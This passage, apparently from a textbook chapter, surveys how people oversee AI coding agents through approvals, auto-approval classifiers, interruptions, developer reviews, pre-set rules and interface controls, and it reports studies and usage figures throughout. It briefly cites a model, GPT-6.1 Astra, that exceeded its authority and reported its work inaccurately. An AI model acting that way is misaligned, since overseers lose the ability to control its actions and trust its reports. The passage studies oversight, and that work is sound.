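| Only the checkout code changed | Compare the files before and after | Other parts of the shop may rely on the old code |
| All tests pass | Run the tests on another computer | No test may cover an order in two parcels |
| The shop now charges postage once | Place a trial order in two parcels | An order in three parcels may still fail |

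If the agent also wrote the new test, the test may contain the same misunderstanding as the repair. It would then pass on any computer even though the repair is wrong, just as the lamp at Three Mile Island went out whether or not the valve had closed.

Public documents about AI agents describe records of what agents do more often than ways to stop or correct them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 such documents, including 46 research papers, to see which harness functions each clearly described. Monitoring records were clearly described in 37 documents. Only six clearly described points at which someone could stop the agent, four described independent checks of the result, and two described ways to undo or repair damage.

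These numbers reflect what developers disclose, so an agent may have protections its documentation omits. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their detail about how agents run, so an average document would probably reveal even less.

### Approving, auto-approving and interrupting

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked by default for approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). This is management by consent applied to each small step, and it meant that users could not start a large task and leave it running. They could instead approve all actions automatically and interrupt if something went wrong, which is closer to management by exception.

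Experienced users auto-approve agents' actions more often than new users do, and also interrupt agents more often. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of them, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. New users interrupted about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users about 9 per cent, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

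Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when needed, with some active monitoring. However, the interruptions are only weak evidence of monitoring, because a person can notice that an agent is slow without following its work. About a third of the interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

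Later figures suggest that approving each step had become a habit. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed. Most requests concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. But the difference is consistent with the idea that people exercise more judgement over a whole task than over one of its many steps.

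Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, so repeated approval seems to have made them less careful.

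The company compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI system, a classifier, blocks any action it rates as risky. The classifier blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers who did. The software developer Simon Willison, who finds auto mode better than constant requests for approval, points out that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

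Evidence from real use suggests the same, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users choose their own settings, so the two groups may have given Claude Code different tasks, and an AI model graded the sessions.

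### How developers oversee their agents

Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues show what people do besides clicking on requests. In July and August 2025, the researchers spoke for about an hour with each of 17 developers who used agents at work at least weekly. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The researchers identified four forms of oversight.

| Form of oversight | Examples |
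|---|---|
| A priori control | Listing actions the agent may never take, maintaining a file of standing instructions |
| Co-planning | Drafting a plan with the agent, dividing the task into small parts |
| Real-time monitoring | Reading the log during a run, pausing or stopping the agent |
| Post hoc review | Reading the changed code, running tests, asking for corrections |

The participants rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the participants had divided their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. Intervening was also unreliable. One developer found that correcting an agent did not get it back on track, and that it was better to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. These developers therefore worked mostly by command control.

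They talked most about reviewing the finished work, which was hard because they understood code less well if they had not written it. They also had to review it all again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else. How carefully they reviewed it depended on the stakes. One approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

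To save time, many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for obvious problems, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary adaptations to systems that are too fast and complex to follow in full. But checking a plan instead of the code works only if the agent keeps to the plan, and the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra show that it may not.

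Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common any of these habits are. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the four forms follow that order. The participants gave agents fairly small tasks, and real-time monitoring may matter more in longer ones.

### What longer tasks do to command control

METR, an American research organisation, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. In May 2026, METR listed the newer Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

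These hours measure how long a skilled person would need to do the task, not how long the agent runs. The estimates come from idealised tests in which nobody interacts with the agent and mistakes have no real consequences.

Most runs are much shorter. In early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, before declining somewhat. A few runs last far longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a user whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three sets of proposed changes. If a fault does damage at the same rate in both cases, the earlier formula gives a seven-hour run 560 times the worst-case exposure of a 45-second turn.

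A success rate of one in two also makes long commands wasteful. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing a five-hour task, and a failure comes to light only at the end. On average it needs two attempts, or ten hours' worth of work. Now suppose the developer divides the task into five one-hour parts and checks each before ordering the next. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour, each part succeeds with probability

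0.5^(1/5) ≈ 0.87

so the agent needs about 1.15 attempts per part. The total is 5 × 1.15, or about 5.7 hours' worth of work. The five checks save about 4.3 hours, provided that they catch every failure and take less time than they save.

Dividing the task prevents a mistake in the first hour from spoiling the other four, but it doesn't make the agent any better. The participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study divided tasks for similar reasons, to make each part easy to test and change.

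Dividing a task into equal parts is not always best, because some steps are harder to undo than others. Shi and DiFranzo recommend checks before consequential or hard-to-reverse actions, when the agent is very uncertain, and when an action affects people other than the user. For the bookshop, a check before a new version goes live would be more useful than one at the end of each hour. The agent would also need to request approval for customer refunds before sending them.

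An agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking limits how much work it does based on a misunderstanding, although Anthropic warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### Setting the rules before the run

If a person can neither follow every step nor wait until the end, much of the control has to come beforehand. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. They give the example of a research leader whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies and scheduling meetings. If she approved every action, she would lose the benefit of having an agent. But if she only checked overall patterns periodically, she could miss a single message that revealed unpublished results to a journalist.

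In one proposal, a human supervisor writes a "normative agenda" of rules, values, and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision to her. The agent acts within this agenda. Afterwards, she reviews its logs and justifications and improves the agenda for the next run. This is more flexible than a directive written once before a mission, because each run can reveal a missing rule.

The plan can fail in four places, which Baum and colleagues call specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The research leader might forget to include a rule, the system might turn a rule into the wrong instruction, the agent might break a rule, or she might miss the problem afterwards. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authority is a failure of compliance, and a better-written agenda would not necessarily prevent it. Inspection is weak if she relies on the agent's own justifications.

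Baum and colleagues hold that the user would have to answer morally for what her agent did, even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. This would discourage people from blaming their agents. It seems harsh if she wrote a clear rule and could not have known that the model might ignore it, but answering for an outcome doesn't have to mean accepting blame. For example, she might owe the people affected an explanation even if the model's developer was at fault.

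The controls on the screen determine how much of such a plan people can carry out. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified six design patterns that regulators could require:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- ways to interrupt the agent or take over from it
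- a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on sensitive pages, such as a bank's website
- rules that users can write for the agent
- memory that users can inspect and edit
- a clear display of whether the agent is working in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and whether the sandbox is still secure

User-written rules and editable memory work like the settings in supervisory control. Users can also control an agent directly during a run by interrupting it or taking over. Watch mode depends on the user's attention, and Feng and colleagues warn that users may become complacent or distracted, as drivers of partly automated cars do.

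The kind of stop button Article 14 requires is also more complicated for an agent than for a simple appliance. Feng and colleagues ask whether an interrupted agent should halt at once or finish its current step, and how it should undo recent actions. An agent, like a crane, needs a safe place to stop. If the bookshop's agent stops halfway through updating 10,000 orders, the shop has two sets of prices.

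Feng and colleagues want regulators to start with features that companies have little commercial reason to provide. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few show whether the sandbox is still secure. The study describes what such features could offer but does not test how well they work.

### Does an AI system have a loop?

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to describing AI decision systems as having a "human in the loop". They think companies and writers use the phrase to make a system sound safe, much as "greenwashing" makes a product sound good for the environment.

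Wilson and colleagues start from Sheridan's diagram of supervisory control, in which the control loop is a path that returns to where it began. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means only giving them information. Wilson and colleagues argue that AI decision systems lack a return path. Software that assesses loan applications, for example, gathers data from many places but does not routinely send its decision back to each of them. Adding a reviewer does not create a control loop, and the phrase "in the loop" does not specify what the reviewer can see or change.

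The phrase can also have legal effects. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a person to the process may leave the people affected with less protection.

Adding a person also does not reliably improve decisions. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations did worse in decision tasks but better in tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to do worse where the AI was better than the human. An approver who overrules good proposals too often would produce the same pattern.

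This criticism fits software that issues a single decision better than it fits a coding agent. The bookshop's agent changes the code, runs the tests and uses the results to choose its next change, which forms a loop. If the harness waits for the developer's approval before each change, she has a definite place in that loop. An agent that rejects job applicants has no such loop, because it never finds out how they would have performed.

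Wilson and colleagues are right that the phrase "human in the loop" conveys little by itself. Anthropic estimates that 73 per cent of the tool calls by its customers' agents appear to have a human in the loop "in some way". Claude classified the calls from limited information, and the estimate does not measure how closely the person examined each action. It would be more useful to know what the person saw, how long they had, and whether they could still change the outcome.

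### Supervising an agent or working with it

Tsamados and colleagues, who use "supervisory control" in the broad sense, go further and argue that it is the wrong model for systems built on foundation models. These systems process information too fast for people to check, often fail to recognise their own limits, and behave too unpredictably for designers to decide in advance when a human should step in. They also depend on people more than older automation did, because users have to keep prompting them and verifying the results.

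In their view, supervision offers only "negative control", which corrects a system after something goes wrong. They prefer human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems share the work and change roles as the situation requires. For this, they say, team members need a shared understanding of the task and of each other's abilities, good two-way communication, the ability to commit to a course of action, and conventions that make their behaviour familiar to each other.

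Some uses of agents show signs of teaming. The developers who drafted plans with their agents were trying to reach a shared understanding before any code existed. Claude Code's requests for clarification are a form of two-way communication, and they suggest that newer models can identify some of the limits that Tsamados and colleagues thought foundation models could not identify in 2024.

Supervision in Sheridan's sense includes planning, teaching and learning as well as correcting errors. Baum and colleagues start from the same five roles and conclude that the supervisor's work should shift towards what happens before and after the run. They also doubt that an agent can share an understanding the way a human colleague does. A manager can ask whether an employee understands why something matters and correct any misunderstanding, but such a conversation with an agent is not guaranteed to change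 how it behaves later.

Teaming would not remove the problem that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra either. A teammate that exceeds its authority and reports its work inaccurately does not meet the requirements of commitment and communication. People who want to work with such an agent as a partner still need the harness to enforce its permissions, and they need records that the agent does not write.

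Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that teaming lacks evidence from practice. They cite O'Neill and colleagues' review of 76 experiments, which found that most took place in laboratories, with simulations and computer games. Most were also short, so little can be learned from them about how a team develops over months of work. Tsamados and colleagues add that the field has no clear measures of whether a team's behaviour is legally and socially acceptable, and that some tasks may be too risky for an unpredictable AI system even with human control.
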